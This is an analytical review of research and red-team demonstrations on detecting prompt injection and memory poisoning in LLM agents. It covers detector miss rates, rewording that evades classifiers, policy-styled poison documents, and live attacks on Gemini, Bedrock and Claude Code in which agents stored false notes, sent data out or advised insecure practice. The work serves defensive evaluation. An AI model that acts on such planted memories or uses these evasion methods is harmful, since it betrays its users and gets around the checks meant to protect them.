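| Direct injections | 54.8% (1.0%) | 53.2% (1.0%) | 83.7% (1.0%) | 31.2% (1.0%) |
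| Jailbreaks | 13.6% (1.3%) | 1.0% (16.6%) | 8.3% (19.6%) | 8.1% (8.8%) |
| Embedded, harmful content | 65.0% (39.7%) | 21.7% (14.5%) | 90.0% (2.7%) | 46.7% (0.1%) |
| Embedded, change of task | 69.3% (39.7%) | 69.3% (14.5%) | 96.7% (2.7%) | 80.5% (0.1%) |

All four detectors missed most of the embedded instructions that changed the task, though they caught most jailbreaks. The comparison is a little unfair because both versions of Prompt Guard 2 also blocked 17–20% of the harmless texts in the jailbreak test. With a threshold that blocked fewer harmless texts, they would have missed more jailbreaks.

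The three trained classifiers also missed more than half of the direct injections, which came from the same dataset as the prompts used to set the threshold. Their miss rates were only 13 to 16 percentage points higher on embedded changes of task. Most of the failure was therefore present before the attacks changed, so a detector's 69% miss rate on new attacks can't be attributed entirely to novelty.

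Resetting the thresholds doesn't fix the trained classifiers' poor detection of embedded attacks. ProtectAI's threshold blocked 39.7% of the harmless emails and tables, far above the intended 1%. When Biswas reset each threshold to block 1% of those documents, the miss rates on changes of task rose to 99.3%, 96.0% and 100%. The AUROC values were 0.42, 0.63 and 0.59, so two of the classifiers ranked these attacks above harmless documents only slightly more often than chance, and ProtectAI's did so less often than chance.

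The judge was different, with an AUROC of 0.909 on the same attacks. It usually scored an attack higher than a harmless document, but most attacks still scored below the threshold. It blocked only 0.1% of harmless documents, so there was room to lower the threshold and catch more attacks. Biswas concludes that the judge failed purely because of poor calibration. This seems too strong, because he doesn't report its miss rate with a reset threshold, and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.909 can still miss many attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. But for a developer with a few labelled examples of the new attacks, the judge looks much easier to fix than the trained classifiers.

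When Biswas added text addressed to the judge, the judge's miss rate on a set of about 210 attacks rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. With the same text added, the two trained classifiers he tested caught far more attacks, probably because the text itself resembled an injection.

To check whether the missed attacks were too weak to work, Biswas ran the embedded attacks on two small Qwen models with no other defence. Of all the attacks, 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. For ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2, the attacks that the classifier missed worked about as often as those it caught.

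### Whether the words or the position gave attacks away

A request for a translation is normal from a user but may be an attack in a stranger's email. A classifier that had learned to recognize prompt injection should therefore rate an instruction as more likely to be an attack when it appears inside a document.

Biswas tested this by scoring innocent-looking and harmful-looking instructions, each both alone and inside a document. Placing the instruction in a document lowered the average score in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the larger Prompt Guard 2 on innocent-looking instructions, where the average rose from 0.001 to 0.005. The biggest change was in ProtectAI's classifier, whose average score for innocent-looking instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070.

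Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful-looking content rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. This fits the larger Prompt Guard 2, which gave harmful-looking instructions clearly higher scores both alone and inside documents. It fits ProtectAI's classifier less well, because innocent-looking instructions on their own averaged more than twice the score of harmful-looking ones. Average scores also don't measure how many attacks got through. An average of 0.070 is above ProtectAI's threshold of 0.028, so the classifier must have blocked some of the embedded instructions. Biswas describes the experiment as exploratory and in need of replication.

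If he is right about Prompt Guard 2, this matters for memory poisoning, because a request to remember someone's favourite brand contains nothing that looks harmful. To catch it, the classifier would have to flag the document for containing an instruction at all, which these detectors did badly.

Truncation may have affected the results for embedded attacks. The classifiers process at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Biswas put the instructions at the end of the documents, so any document over the limit would have had its instructions cut off. He reports that none of 250 inputs exceeded 206 tokens and that the median was 19. But the main test had 210 embedded attacks, and 19 tokens is very short for an email or table with an instruction appended. He may have measured the instructions without their documents, in which case the check doesn't rule out truncation.

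Two other results suggest that cut-off instructions don't explain all of the classifiers' failures. Biswas also surrounded innocent-looking instructions with up to 600 characters of ordinary text, which should fit easily within 512 tokens. ProtectAI's average score fell to 0.007, compared with 0.600 for the same length of neutral padding. Fomin tested Prompt Guard 2 by splitting long inputs into 512-token pieces and using the highest score, so the classifier processed the whole text. It still missed 62.7% of indirect attacks.

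The samples in Biswas's study are also small. The 150 changes of task are 30 examples of each of five types, all from one benchmark. The 95% confidence interval for each of the two 69.3% miss rates runs from 62% to about 77%. This interval accounts only for chance variation among attacks like these, so a different benchmark could give a quite different miss rate.

### What new wording costs the attacker

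Biswas's most direct test of novel phrasing compared 91 of the embedded attacks with automatically reworded versions meant to keep the same instruction. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 59.3% of the originals and 98.9% of the reworded attacks. ProtectAI's classifier missed 64.8% of the originals and 86.8% of the reworded attacks.

Rewording also weakened the attacks. On one of the small Qwen models, 38.5% of the originals worked, compared with 15.4% of the versions chosen to evade Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% of those chosen to evade ProtectAI. About one attack in six got past the classifier and still worked. Biswas treats this rate as a lower limit because he expects a more determined attacker to do better. Even so, miss rates alone would have greatly overstated how effective the rewording was.

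Mild wording might weaken a memory-poisoning attack less than it weakened the attacks Biswas tested. In those attacks, the model had to obey the reworded instruction immediately. An agent that freely saves useful-looking information may store a sentence with much less forceful wording. His experiment can't settle this, because no agent in it had a memory.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports an even more dramatic failure on paraphrased attacks. It concerns one component of prompt-shield, an open-source detection system that he develops. The component looks for abrupt changes in writing style within a document. On a benchmark that he built with knowledge of how it worked, it had a perfect F1 score of 1.0. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked texts that really are attacks, with the detection rate:

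F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

He then tested the component on 50 business documents that nobody had used to design it, 30 of which contained paraphrased attacks. The component's F1 score was zero. He had tuned it on commands in capital letters, but the new attacks used the same conversational style as the text around them.

This is good evidence against trusting a detector's score on a benchmark built around that detector, but it doesn't test an instruction classifier. The component measures style, not instructions, and Munirathinam had switched off the trained classifier in his system. A combination of the style component, fixed rules and phrase matching against known attacks still caught 22 of the 30. Its F1 score of 0.815 implies that it also blocked 2 of the 20 harmless documents. The documents came from templates, and there were so few documents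 that these rates are only rough.

Munirathinam's tests of the fixed rules alone better show how much detection depends on obvious wording. Across 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks, the rules caught an average of about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only about 37% of embedded instructions that read like ordinary requests. A trained classifier should handle rewording better than a list of patterns. But the gap shows that a test full of blatant commands can overstate how well any detector works.

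### Harmless texts that look like attacks

Detectors can also wrongly block new harmless texts. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors on a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts. They kept each text and its paraphrases in the same data split, so that no detector was tested on a paraphrase of a text it had trained on. The best detector, built on DeBERTa, had an average F1 score of 0.988 over five training runs and blocked only 1.2% of the harmless texts in the ordinary test.

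It then blocked 31.4% of 872 harmless texts from public collections of conversations and instructions, chosen because they dealt with subjects such as security, system prompts or model behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to hijack the model's role. The simplest of the three detectors, which relies on counts of words and word pairs, gave this request an attack score of 0.850.

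These texts are a stress test, so the 31.4% is not an estimate of how much normal traffic a detector would block. It is closer to what might happen in a conversation between an assistant and someone who works on AI security. Even there it may be too high or too low, because memories are usually shorter and plainer than chat prompts.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but not by enough in Shire and Kim's tests. None of the three detectors, in any training run, had a threshold that gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test and blocked at most 10% of the 872 texts. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6%, 24.1% and 27.7%. In one run, the DeBERTa detector gave scores of 0.9 or more to about a third of a larger stress set, which included these texts and 600 that the researchers had written. These false alarms were high-confidence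 errors, as were the attacks that Biswas's detectors missed.

More training data helped only with texts similar to the new examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless texts about security to the training data, written in much the same way as their own 600 test texts. The DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate on those 600 fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, with no loss on the ordinary test. On the 872 texts from public collections, the rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. The rate for a smaller detector built on DistilBERT fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, but the change was not statistically significant across training runs.

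A developer who had written both the extra examples and the test would have concluded that the problem was solved. Harmless texts from the same kind of public source might still solve it, but Shire and Kim didn't try them. For an agent's memory, that would mean collecting real notes from the agent's users.

### How new the attacks were

Some detectors did well on attacks they had never seen, as the probe did on InjecAgent. Another example comes from Shire and Kim, who tested detectors on attacks that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and programming, after removing any that closely matched a training text. The DistilBERT detector caught at least 99% of the attacks in the first three fields but only 43.5% of the programming attacks, though the word-count detector caught 91.6% of those. Across all four fields, the DeBERTa detector had an F1 score of 0.960.

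This is evidence that a classifier can handle new subjects, but it is weaker evidence about new strategies. Shire and Kim assume an attacker who uses the same six strategies throughout, and GPT-4o-mini had also written many of the training texts. In their test of attacks disguised by small changes to individual characters, the DeBERTa and DistilBERT detectors each caught about 99%, but the training data already contained the same kinds of disguise.

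Leaving out a dataset tests a classifier on attacks less like its training data than a random split does, but the remaining datasets may still use similar strategies. Fomin therefore also left out whole categories of attack. When the probe was trained without openly harmful requests, its accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For indirect injections, accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%, and detection of the LLMail attacks improved. The probe seems to have learned to detect indirect injections mostly from other kinds of attack, so adding another dataset of indirect injections may do little to improve detection of new ones.

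Outsiders often can't tell which attacks are new to a released classifier. Biswas's jailbreaks came from a different dataset than the one he used to set the thresholds, but he notes that they resemble what the classifiers were built to catch. Although he treats the direct injections as the familiar case, they may have been less like the classifiers' training data than the jailbreaks were. This could explain why all three classifiers missed far more of the direct injections.

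Three of these studies tested ProtectAI's classifier, and its detection rate varied widely with the attacks used. It caught 86% of attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test, 45% of Biswas's direct injections and 8% of Fomin's indirect ones. Different thresholds don't explain this order, because Biswas used a much lower threshold than Shire and Kim and the classifier still missed more attacks.

A developer also cannot predict the misses by measuring how different the new attacks look. Biswas trained a model to distinguish the direct injections from each of his other sets of attacks, using numerical representations of their meaning. It separated each set almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. The jailbreaks were as far from the direct injections as the embedded attacks were by this measure, yet the classifiers caught most of the jailbreaks. The earlier bound on misses under distribution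 shift therefore has little practical use here.

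## Tests of classifiers on memory poisoning

A detector's results on one kind of attack predict little about its results on another, so developers worried about memory poisoning have to test for it directly. In four studies from 2026, detection ranges from almost perfect to none, and much of the difference comes from the choice of attacks. Some of the studies include false notes that contain no instruction.

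### Attacks with and without a command

To build MPBench, Dash and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a template for each type of attack, a setting such as email or web browsing, and an aim such as stealing passwords. Its 2,997 harmless cases include texts that an agent should store and texts that it should ignore.

Dash and colleagues tested the trained classifier PIGuard, the prompted judge PromptArmor, and DataFilter and CommandSans, which remove injected instructions from a text. They don't explain when they counted a removal as a detection. The table gives the share of attacks each defence detected and the share of harmless texts it flagged, before and after they retrained or adapted it for memory poisoning.

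| Defence | All attacks | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
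| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor did best, but it missed about a third of all attacks and well over half of the weak-signal ones. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more than twice as often as it flagged attacks.

These percentages seem to come from a sample of the benchmark, because nearly all of them match whole numbers of texts out of 180 strong-signal attacks, 120 weak-signal attacks and 300 harmless texts. If those were the sample sizes, the 95% confidence interval for PromptArmor's detection rate on weak-signal attacks is about 34% to 51%. PromptArmor runs on Llama-3.1-70B, which also wrote the attacks. This might have made them easier or harder for PromptArmor to detect.

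Dash and colleagues describe weak-signal attacks as semantically indistinguishable from legitimate content. This can't be true of the whole set, because PromptArmor flagged 42.50% of the attacks and only 1.00% of the harmless texts. Ignoring sampling error, the total variation distance between the attacks and the harmless texts must be at least 0.41.

A likely reason is that the attacks' harmful aims sometimes show in the text. One example is a network guide that presents entering credentials at an outside address as standard procedure. It contains no command, but a judge that can recognize phishing might still flag it. A false note that changed only a number, like the playlist count in Karunanidhi's test, would contain much less evidence of an attack.

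### Retraining for memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues report that retraining or adapting the defences did not meaningfully improve detection. They suggest that the weakness is therefore structural rather than caused by the model or its training data, but their results only partly support this.

After retraining, CommandSans's detection rate was about nine points higher, and its false-positive rate had fallen from 45.00% to 8.67%. The gap between the two rates had been 7 points, which is barely better than blocking texts at random, and it grew to 52.

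PIGuard's overall gain was also about nine points, but its detection of weak-signal attacks rose much more, from 18.34% to 46.66%, while its detection of strong-signal attacks fell from 51.67% to 48.33%. A lower threshold could explain the extra false positives but not the fall, because lowering a threshold never reduces detection. PIGuard must have learned something about weak-signal attacks, but it may have learned to recognise the style of Llama's templates, in which case the gain would disappear against an attacker who writes differently.

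The PromptArmor result is weak evidence about training data. PromptArmor is a prompted judge, so adapting it presumably meant changing its prompt. Prompt changes made a large difference in Fomin's tests, and the new prompt may simply have been worse.

The best evidence for a structural limit is that all three adapted defences ended up between 42% and 47% on weak-signal attacks, although two had started far lower. They may all have reached the point where the remaining false notes look like true ones. But with about 120 attacks, each figure is uncertain by roughly nine points either way, and the defences had different false-positive rates.

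PIGuard's retraining also seems to have been too weak for the test to show a limit on what classifiers can detect. Strong-signal attacks are supposed to contain a recognisable marker, yet the retrained classifier missed more than half of them. Repetition attacks, some of which contain no command, make up a third of the strong-signal attacks in the full benchmark. Even if they also made up a third of the test and PIGuard missed every one, it must have missed more than a quarter of the attacks that contained an explicit or conditional command. A classifier properly trained on such commands should do better, so it might also do better on weak-signal attacks.

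Whether new wording could explain the remaining misses depends on what was in the training data. Dash and colleagues say only that they retrained the defences on memory-poisoning data. They don't report how many examples they used, which types of attack these covered, or how they kept the training and test cases apart. Unfamiliar strategies could explain the retrained PIGuard's 47.67% only if the training data left out some of the attack types in the test, and what they report isn't enough to tell whether it did.

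### High scores on known templates

Detection was far better in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, but all the attacks they used to test detectors contained an instruction.

In a separate experiment, they tested how much an attack's presentation affects the assistant itself. They inserted the same false notes into the same 500 documents using two templates. A template from earlier work, which presents the note as part of a user review, got it into GPT-5.4's memory in 3.0% of cases, while their own optimised template succeeded in 99.4%. The templates differ in format as well as wording, so wording may not account for the whole gap. The gap was smaller on DeepSeek V4-Pro, where the rates were 79.0% and 96.2%.

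Attacks using the weaker template hardly ever work on GPT-5.4, so testing a detector only on them would show little about how much protection it adds, even if it caught every one. The optimised template is a more realistic threat, but it is a single pattern that works in hundreds of documents. A developer who obtained one copy could train a classifier to recognise it, but getting that classifier to recognise a new template would be harder.

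Pulipaka and colleagues' document scanner has excellent scores, but they don't show whether an instruction classifier alone can stop memory poisoning when the attack wording is new. The scanner detects whether a document contains an injected passage and marks where it begins and ends, so that the system can cut out only that part. The researchers tested five language models in this role on 900 documents, each with one attack inserted at a random place.

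The best model, Gemma-4-26B, detected at least 99.9% of attacks in each of three document collections. It located 95.5%, 95.8% and 98.5% of them, and Pulipaka and colleagues report the average as a localisation score above 0.96. A location counted as correct if its start and end phrases roughly matched the real ones, so cutting out the located passage could still leave part of an attack behind. The smallest model detected between 67.5% and 85.5% of attacks.

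None of the models flagged a clean document. The clean documents were texts such as news articles, court decisions and company filings, which rarely address an AI assistant. A scanner might produce more false positives on a user's notes about prompt injection or on saved instructions for an agent.

The attacks came from 20 fixed templates. Ten were designed to change the assistant's memory, and ten were general attacks, such as attempts to override its instructions. The scanner had no labelled training set, but several of the general attacks are well known and probably appeared in the underlying models' training data.

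Gemma located the memory attacks at least as well as the general ones, although the memory attacks are probably less well known. This is some evidence that a prompted judge can handle unfamiliar attacks if they contain a clear instruction. However, the scanner's scores come from the fixed templates, so they are not evidence about an attacker who adapts. When Pulipaka and colleagues let an attacker revise the template against a defensive prompt, the success rate on one model rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

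Pulipaka and colleagues' probes, which classify a model's internal activations, also scored well. The tests used 125 documents in three versions each: clean, with an attack at the end, and with an attack at a random position. The best single-layer probes had AUROC values between 0.93 and 0.99 on six models, and combining layers often gave more than 0.95.

These values come from cross-validation, meaning repeated training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Each part had the same proportion of attacks. Balancing the parts this way doesn't by itself keep the three versions of a document in the same part, so a probe may have been tested on a false note that was also in its training data.

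Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes on attacks at the end of a document and tested them on attacks elsewhere. This changed the AUROC by less than 0.005, so the probes weren't just reacting to the end of a document. They could still have learned to recognise the attack template, because only its position had changed. Pulipaka and colleagues report no test on templates left out of training, so an AUROC above 0.95 doesn't show that the probes can detect new ones.

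Another test measured how well a probe trained on one model works on another. After the researchers aligned the two models' activations, the probe usually had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.85 on the second model, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on that model. This result could help a developer who switches models, but the test didn't involve new attacks.

The experiment also can't give a useful miss rate at a low false-positive rate, because with only 125 clean documents, one mistake is already 0.8%. The probes seem to detect attempted attacks whether or not they would work. GPT-OSS-20B stored none of the false notes, yet probes on its activations were among the most accurate. This is mostly an advantage for a screen, though some of the attacks it catches would have failed anyway.

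### Poison written as company policy

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier trained on memory poisoning detected none of their attacks. They built a system of three agents that write financial or healthcare reports and share a document store. One at a time, they added documents written as compliance policies to make the agents include customer or patient identifiers that must stay out of the reports.

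Four classifiers checked 70 of these documents at upload and when each agent retrieved them, and also checked the finished reports. IBM's Granite Guardian and ServiceNow's AprielGuard, the one trained on memory poisoning, flagged nothing at any point. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged 30% of the reports and 14.3% of the documents at upload. These detailed results contradict the abstract, which reports zero detections for all four classifiers.

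LlamaGuard and Granite Guardian are also poor stand-ins for an instruction classifier, because they mainly check for harmful content and, in Granite Guardian's case, jailbreaks. A request to put a customer number in a report is neither, so their failure to keep the documents out of the store is unsurprising and matters less than AprielGuard's.

That failure does not show how often AprielGuard would miss memory poisoning in general, because Ahad and colleagues wanted documents that classifiers would pass. They also had three people rate the machine-written ones, and kept only those that seemed plausible and raised little concern. Their 508 checks without a detection include repeated checks of the same documents, so the figure overstates the size of the sample. The study does show that documents of this kind exist and can affect agents.

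How much these documents affect agents is less certain. The 65 documents that met the study's criteria, which included having some effect, raised the share of outputs containing a forbidden identifier by an average of 69 percentage points on the main model and by averages of 51 to 64 points on the four others. But the success rate was 19% when measured by searching for the literal identifier and 88% when judged by a language model.

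Ahad and colleagues attribute the missed detections to the policy format. To test this, they rewrote five of the documents as bare commands. WildGuard then blocked four of the five, which supports their explanation. AprielGuard blocked only one. It had blocked none of the 65 policy documents, but one block in five is too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. AprielGuard may not classify a request to include a customer number as an attack, however it is worded.

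All four classifiers, including AprielGuard, flagged all ten test entries that Ahad and colleagues wrote in the style of more conventional attacks. Five imitated MINJA, in which the attacker can only send queries to the agent, and five imitated AgentPoison, which uses a hidden trigger. This shows that the classifiers were working, but five entries per attack are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. The 95% confidence interval for five detections out of five goes down to 48%.

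Many of the policy documents tell the agents what to do, as a policy does, so they aren't clearly attacks without instructions. Ahad and colleagues say that their attack contains no directive, but one of their own defences works by removing directives about which fields to include. Ten of the documents were more abstract and didn't name the forbidden field, and these also influenced the agents.

An instruction classifier could learn to flag policy language, but genuine compliance policies also tell people what a report must contain. More training examples would help only if false policies differed from real ones in some consistent way. If they don't, the classifier can't tell them apart from the text alone, as with the expense rule.

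### Harm that depends on other notes or later events

Each poisoned text described so far could do its damage by itself. Gao and colleagues also tested attacks whose effect depends on other notes or on a later task. They divide their cases into three levels. At level 1, a single note contains an openly harmful claim. At level 2, the attacker spreads the claim over several notes that each look plausible. At level 3, a note has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as preparing a monthly report.

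They argue that a check when memory is written can stop level 1 but is inherently prone to miss the other two, because their harm isn't visible yet. To test this, they ran 1,227 cases on ten models and measured the corruption rate, the share of cases in which the agent's later response matched what the attacker wanted. The table shows the average corruption rates with no defence and with three of the defences they tried.

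| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% |
| Consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% |
| Prompt Guard | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 27.65% |
| Language-model judge | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% |

The consistency check, which runs when a note is written, fits their argument best. It removed 89% of the corruption at level 1, 56% at level 2 and 64% at level 3.

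The language-model judge also ran when entries were written to memory, and it reduced corruption by 73% at level 1, 57% at level 2 and 75% at level 3. It was about as effective at level 3 as at level 1, which is hard to reconcile with a general failure to detect delayed attacks.

Gao and colleagues' example of a level-3 attack tells the agent to send a copy of a certain report to an outside address. The effect comes later, but the instruction is already in the text when the agent stores it. An instruction classifier could detect it at that point, and if it didn't, better training might help. Their level-1 example, by contrast, is a false statement with no instruction. The levels describe when harm becomes visible, so an attack's level doesn't indicate whether its text contains a command.

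In the level-2 example, a false claim about a server is spread over three notes. The first two are harmless, but the third contains the attacker's address, as the level-1 note does. A check that blocked the third note would stop the attack.

The test of Prompt Guard, Meta's earlier instruction classifier, comes closest to testing such a classifier by itself. Prompt Guard cut the overall corruption rate by more than half, but still left more than a quarter of all cases corrupted. Meta released it in 2024, before Gao and colleagues wrote their cases, so its training data can't have included these particular attacks, though it may have included similar ones. Its result is the most encouraging for a classifier on new memory attacks. The two defences from *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, which use trust scores, did about as well, with corruption rates of 30.82%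 and 27.27%.

Gao and colleagues report a corruption rate, which is different from a miss rate. For the effect of their defences on normal use, they give accuracy on clean tasks rather than a false-positive rate. With Prompt Guard, the agents' accuracy on these tasks fell only from 94.40% to 93.27%. But each task depends on certain memories, so accuracy could stay the same even if the classifier blocked harmless notes that the task didn't need.

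To find out whether level-2 harm really comes from several notes together, Gao and colleagues removed notes from what the agent had retrieved and ran the task again. Let Δᵢ be the change in the response after removing note i, and let Δᵢⱼ be the change after removing notes i and j together. They define the interaction between the two notes as

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

Suppose the attack needs both notes, and stopping it counts as a change of 1. Removing either note stops the attack, as does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each note instead contributes half of the effect independently, Ω = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.

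The average interaction for level-2 attacks was 0.176, while removing all of an attack's notes lowered the score for matching the attacker's target by 0.478. The notes therefore depended on each other, but far less than if every attack had needed all its notes. This fits the example in which most of the danger comes from the last note.

Level-2 attacks also depend on the agent retrieving all their notes together. Across the defences that check notes when they are written, 38.59% of level-2 attacks got into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve the complete set. When the agent did retrieve the complete set, 83.6% of the attacks changed its response. A detector may therefore appear to stop attacks that failed at retrieval.

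### Sorting the misses

A detector can miss a poisoned text because the wording is new, because the text contains no instruction, or because the harm becomes visible only when several notes are read together. The texts in MPBench can be roughly divided into those with a recognisable marker and those without one, called weak-signal here. If the test had the sample sizes inferred above, PromptArmor missed 97 attacks, of which 69 (71%) were weak-signal, and PIGuard missed 185, of which 98 were weak-signal. After retraining, PIGuard missed 157, of which only 64 were weak-signal, so most of the attacks it then missed had a recognisable marker.

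AprielGuard missed four of five bare commands that had ordinary wording, so missing a strong-signal attack doesn't prove that the wording was too new. To show that new wording causes misses, researchers would have to train a classifier on some families of memory attack and compare its miss rates on those families and on others. None of the four studies reports such a comparison. Judging by other prompt injections, new wording probably causes some of the misses in memory poisoning, but how many is unknown.

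There is better evidence that detectors struggle with attacks that contain no instruction, although many of these are still detectable. PromptArmor caught 42.50% of the weak-signal attacks, perhaps because some had suspicious subjects. The consistency check prevented most of the damage at level 1, where a false note may contradict something the agent already knows. The hardest false notes to catch will be those that sound innocent and contradict nothing in memory. The false compliance policies are a related problem, because they do contain instructions, but ones that a company might really have issued.

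Only the level-2 attacks spread harm across several entries, and probably not all of them do, since a single note can contain enough to reveal the attack. When every note is harmless alone, a detector would have to examine related notes together and predict which ones the agent will later retrieve at the same time.

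## Live red-team demonstrations and reports from deployed products

Security researchers also attack working products, a practice called red-teaming, and publish some of the attacks that succeed. Their demonstrations show that memory poisoning can happen outside a benchmark. They are weaker evidence about instruction classifiers, because none of four prominent demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 shows any sign that a classifier checked the poisoned text.

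### Four demonstrations

The security researcher Johann Rehberger used a document to put false personal details into the memory of Google's Gemini Advanced. He uploaded the document and asked for a summary, and by the end of the conversation Gemini had stored a false nickname, an age of 102 and a belief that the Earth is flat. When he then asked Gemini for his age, it relied on the false memory. Rehberger describes the demonstration in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, and a listing in the OECD's incident monitor, *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), dates it to February 2025.

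Before the attack, Gemini already generally avoided using sensitive tools while processing untrusted content, and this restriction seemed to cover the memory tool. Rehberger's document got around it by delaying the memory write until the user had replied, so that Gemini treated the write as the user's own request. The restriction limits when a tool may run and doesn't judge wording, so the attack doesn't show a classifier failing. Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he had reported the general technique. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low but left open the possibility of a fix. An attentive user might have noticed the attack, because Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory.

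In *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025), Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, attacked a travel chatbot it had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. A user gave the chatbot a link to a malicious page. Hidden text on the page caused the chatbot to include the attacker's instructions in its summary of the session, which Bedrock stored. Several days later, the chatbot booked a trip for the same user as normal, but also sent the booking details to an outside domain. The user saw nothing unusual in either session.

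Unit 42 had left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for prompt attacks, switched off. Amazon responded that Guardrails protects effectively when developers turn on its prompt-attack policy. Unit 42 agrees that Guardrails and a check on user input can mitigate this attack, but it reports no test with either one on. The input check might have had little to examine, since the user typed only a link and the malicious text was on the linked page. Unit 42's article also recommends a product that its own company, Palo Alto Networks, sells for blocking such attacks.

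In MemoryTrap, Cisco researchers poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, discussed the attack in an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. Anthropic had already responded by then. The user asked Claude Code to set up a code repository and agreed to install a software package. A program in the package then overwrote the agent's memory files directly. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, which gave the poisoned notes a lot of authority.

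Cisco first stored a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. With other notes in memory, the agent advised the user, without a security warning, to put a secret access key directly in a source file, where anyone with access to the code could read it.

A classifier that screens documents or the agent's proposed memories would not have checked these notes, because the agent didn't write them. A classifier that checked the files at the start of each session might have caught them. MemoryTrap therefore doesn't test how well a classifier handles new wording. In Claude Code version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting users' memories into the system prompt. It told Cisco that Claude Code treats a machine's user, and any program running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

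The fourth demonstration didn't involve a deployed product, so there was no vendor to respond. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan, who works for the security company Forcepoint, imagines a company's travel assistant that reads a web page and stores a fake booking service as the official provider for emergencies. A month later, a user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake service. The sample memory record in the article is dated 17 July 2026. Faizan calls the accompanying program a concept and not a full attack. It contains no language model and stores text that matches a few fixed patterns. He wrote those patterns to match his own malicious page, so the attack was bound to succeed.

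The defended version of the program uses rules instead of a trained classifier. A memory gets 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed it and 25 more for each of four kinds of wording it contains, such as a claim to be official or a word related to suppliers. The assistant refuses to use any memory that scores 50 or more. This stops the fake booking service, but it would also block an unconfirmed note that the user likes aisle seats when booking flights, because "booking" is on the list of words.

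### What a single success can prove

If a researcher gets a false note past a classifier that was running and checked the text, then the classifier doesn't stop every attack, however many other attempts it blocked. Calculating its miss rate would require knowing how many attempts there were and how the researcher chose them.

A successful live attack shows that the classifier generalises badly only if the wording was new to it, and outsiders can rarely check this because companies seldom publish their training data. A researcher may invent a wording independently and still come close to an example the developer already had. The developer could check, but has little reason to publicise the result if the classifier failed on familiar wording.

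Even with the training data, one successful attack wouldn't always show why the classifier failed. It may miss a new wording because its threshold is too high, the software cut off part of the document, or the text contains no instruction. Running a familiar attack through the same system would help separate these explanations. If the classifier also misses the familiar attack, novelty probably isn't the main problem.

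The malicious texts in the Gemini and Bedrock demonstrations contained instructions, which made them strong-signal attacks that a working classifier might have caught. These cases therefore don't show that classifiers are useless against memory poisoning. However, Amazon's assurance is not a measured detection rate.

Readers also need to know the number of failed attempts, because one published success barely helps them tell a system that stops 99% of attempts from one that stops half. Suppose a researcher tries up to 300 independent wordings and publishes the first that works. If each has a 1% chance of working, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If each has a 50% chance, success is practically certain.

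If the researcher had committed to publishing the result of a single attempt, a success would be 50 times as likely against the weaker system. A published attack would therefore be much more informative if it included the number of attempts, which Rehberger, Unit 42 and Cisco don't report.

In another experiment, Pulipaka and colleagues tried 20 versions of an attack on the same 30 cases, with no added defence. On GPT-5.4, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the version. Direct requests to save something worked 97.5% of the time on average, compared with 8.3% for soft hints. A demonstrator who published only one version could therefore make the assistant look defenceless or immune, depending on which one they chose.

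The most successful versions most resembled instructions, which should be the easiest for a classifier to recognise. If an attacker softens the wording to get past a classifier, the assistant may therefore no longer save the note, unless it is an agent that stores statements freely.

Published successes could also understate the problem, because attackers have good reason to keep a working wording secret and companies rarely publish the attacks that got through. The public record is therefore biased in both directions, and we can't tell which bias is larger by counting demonstrations.

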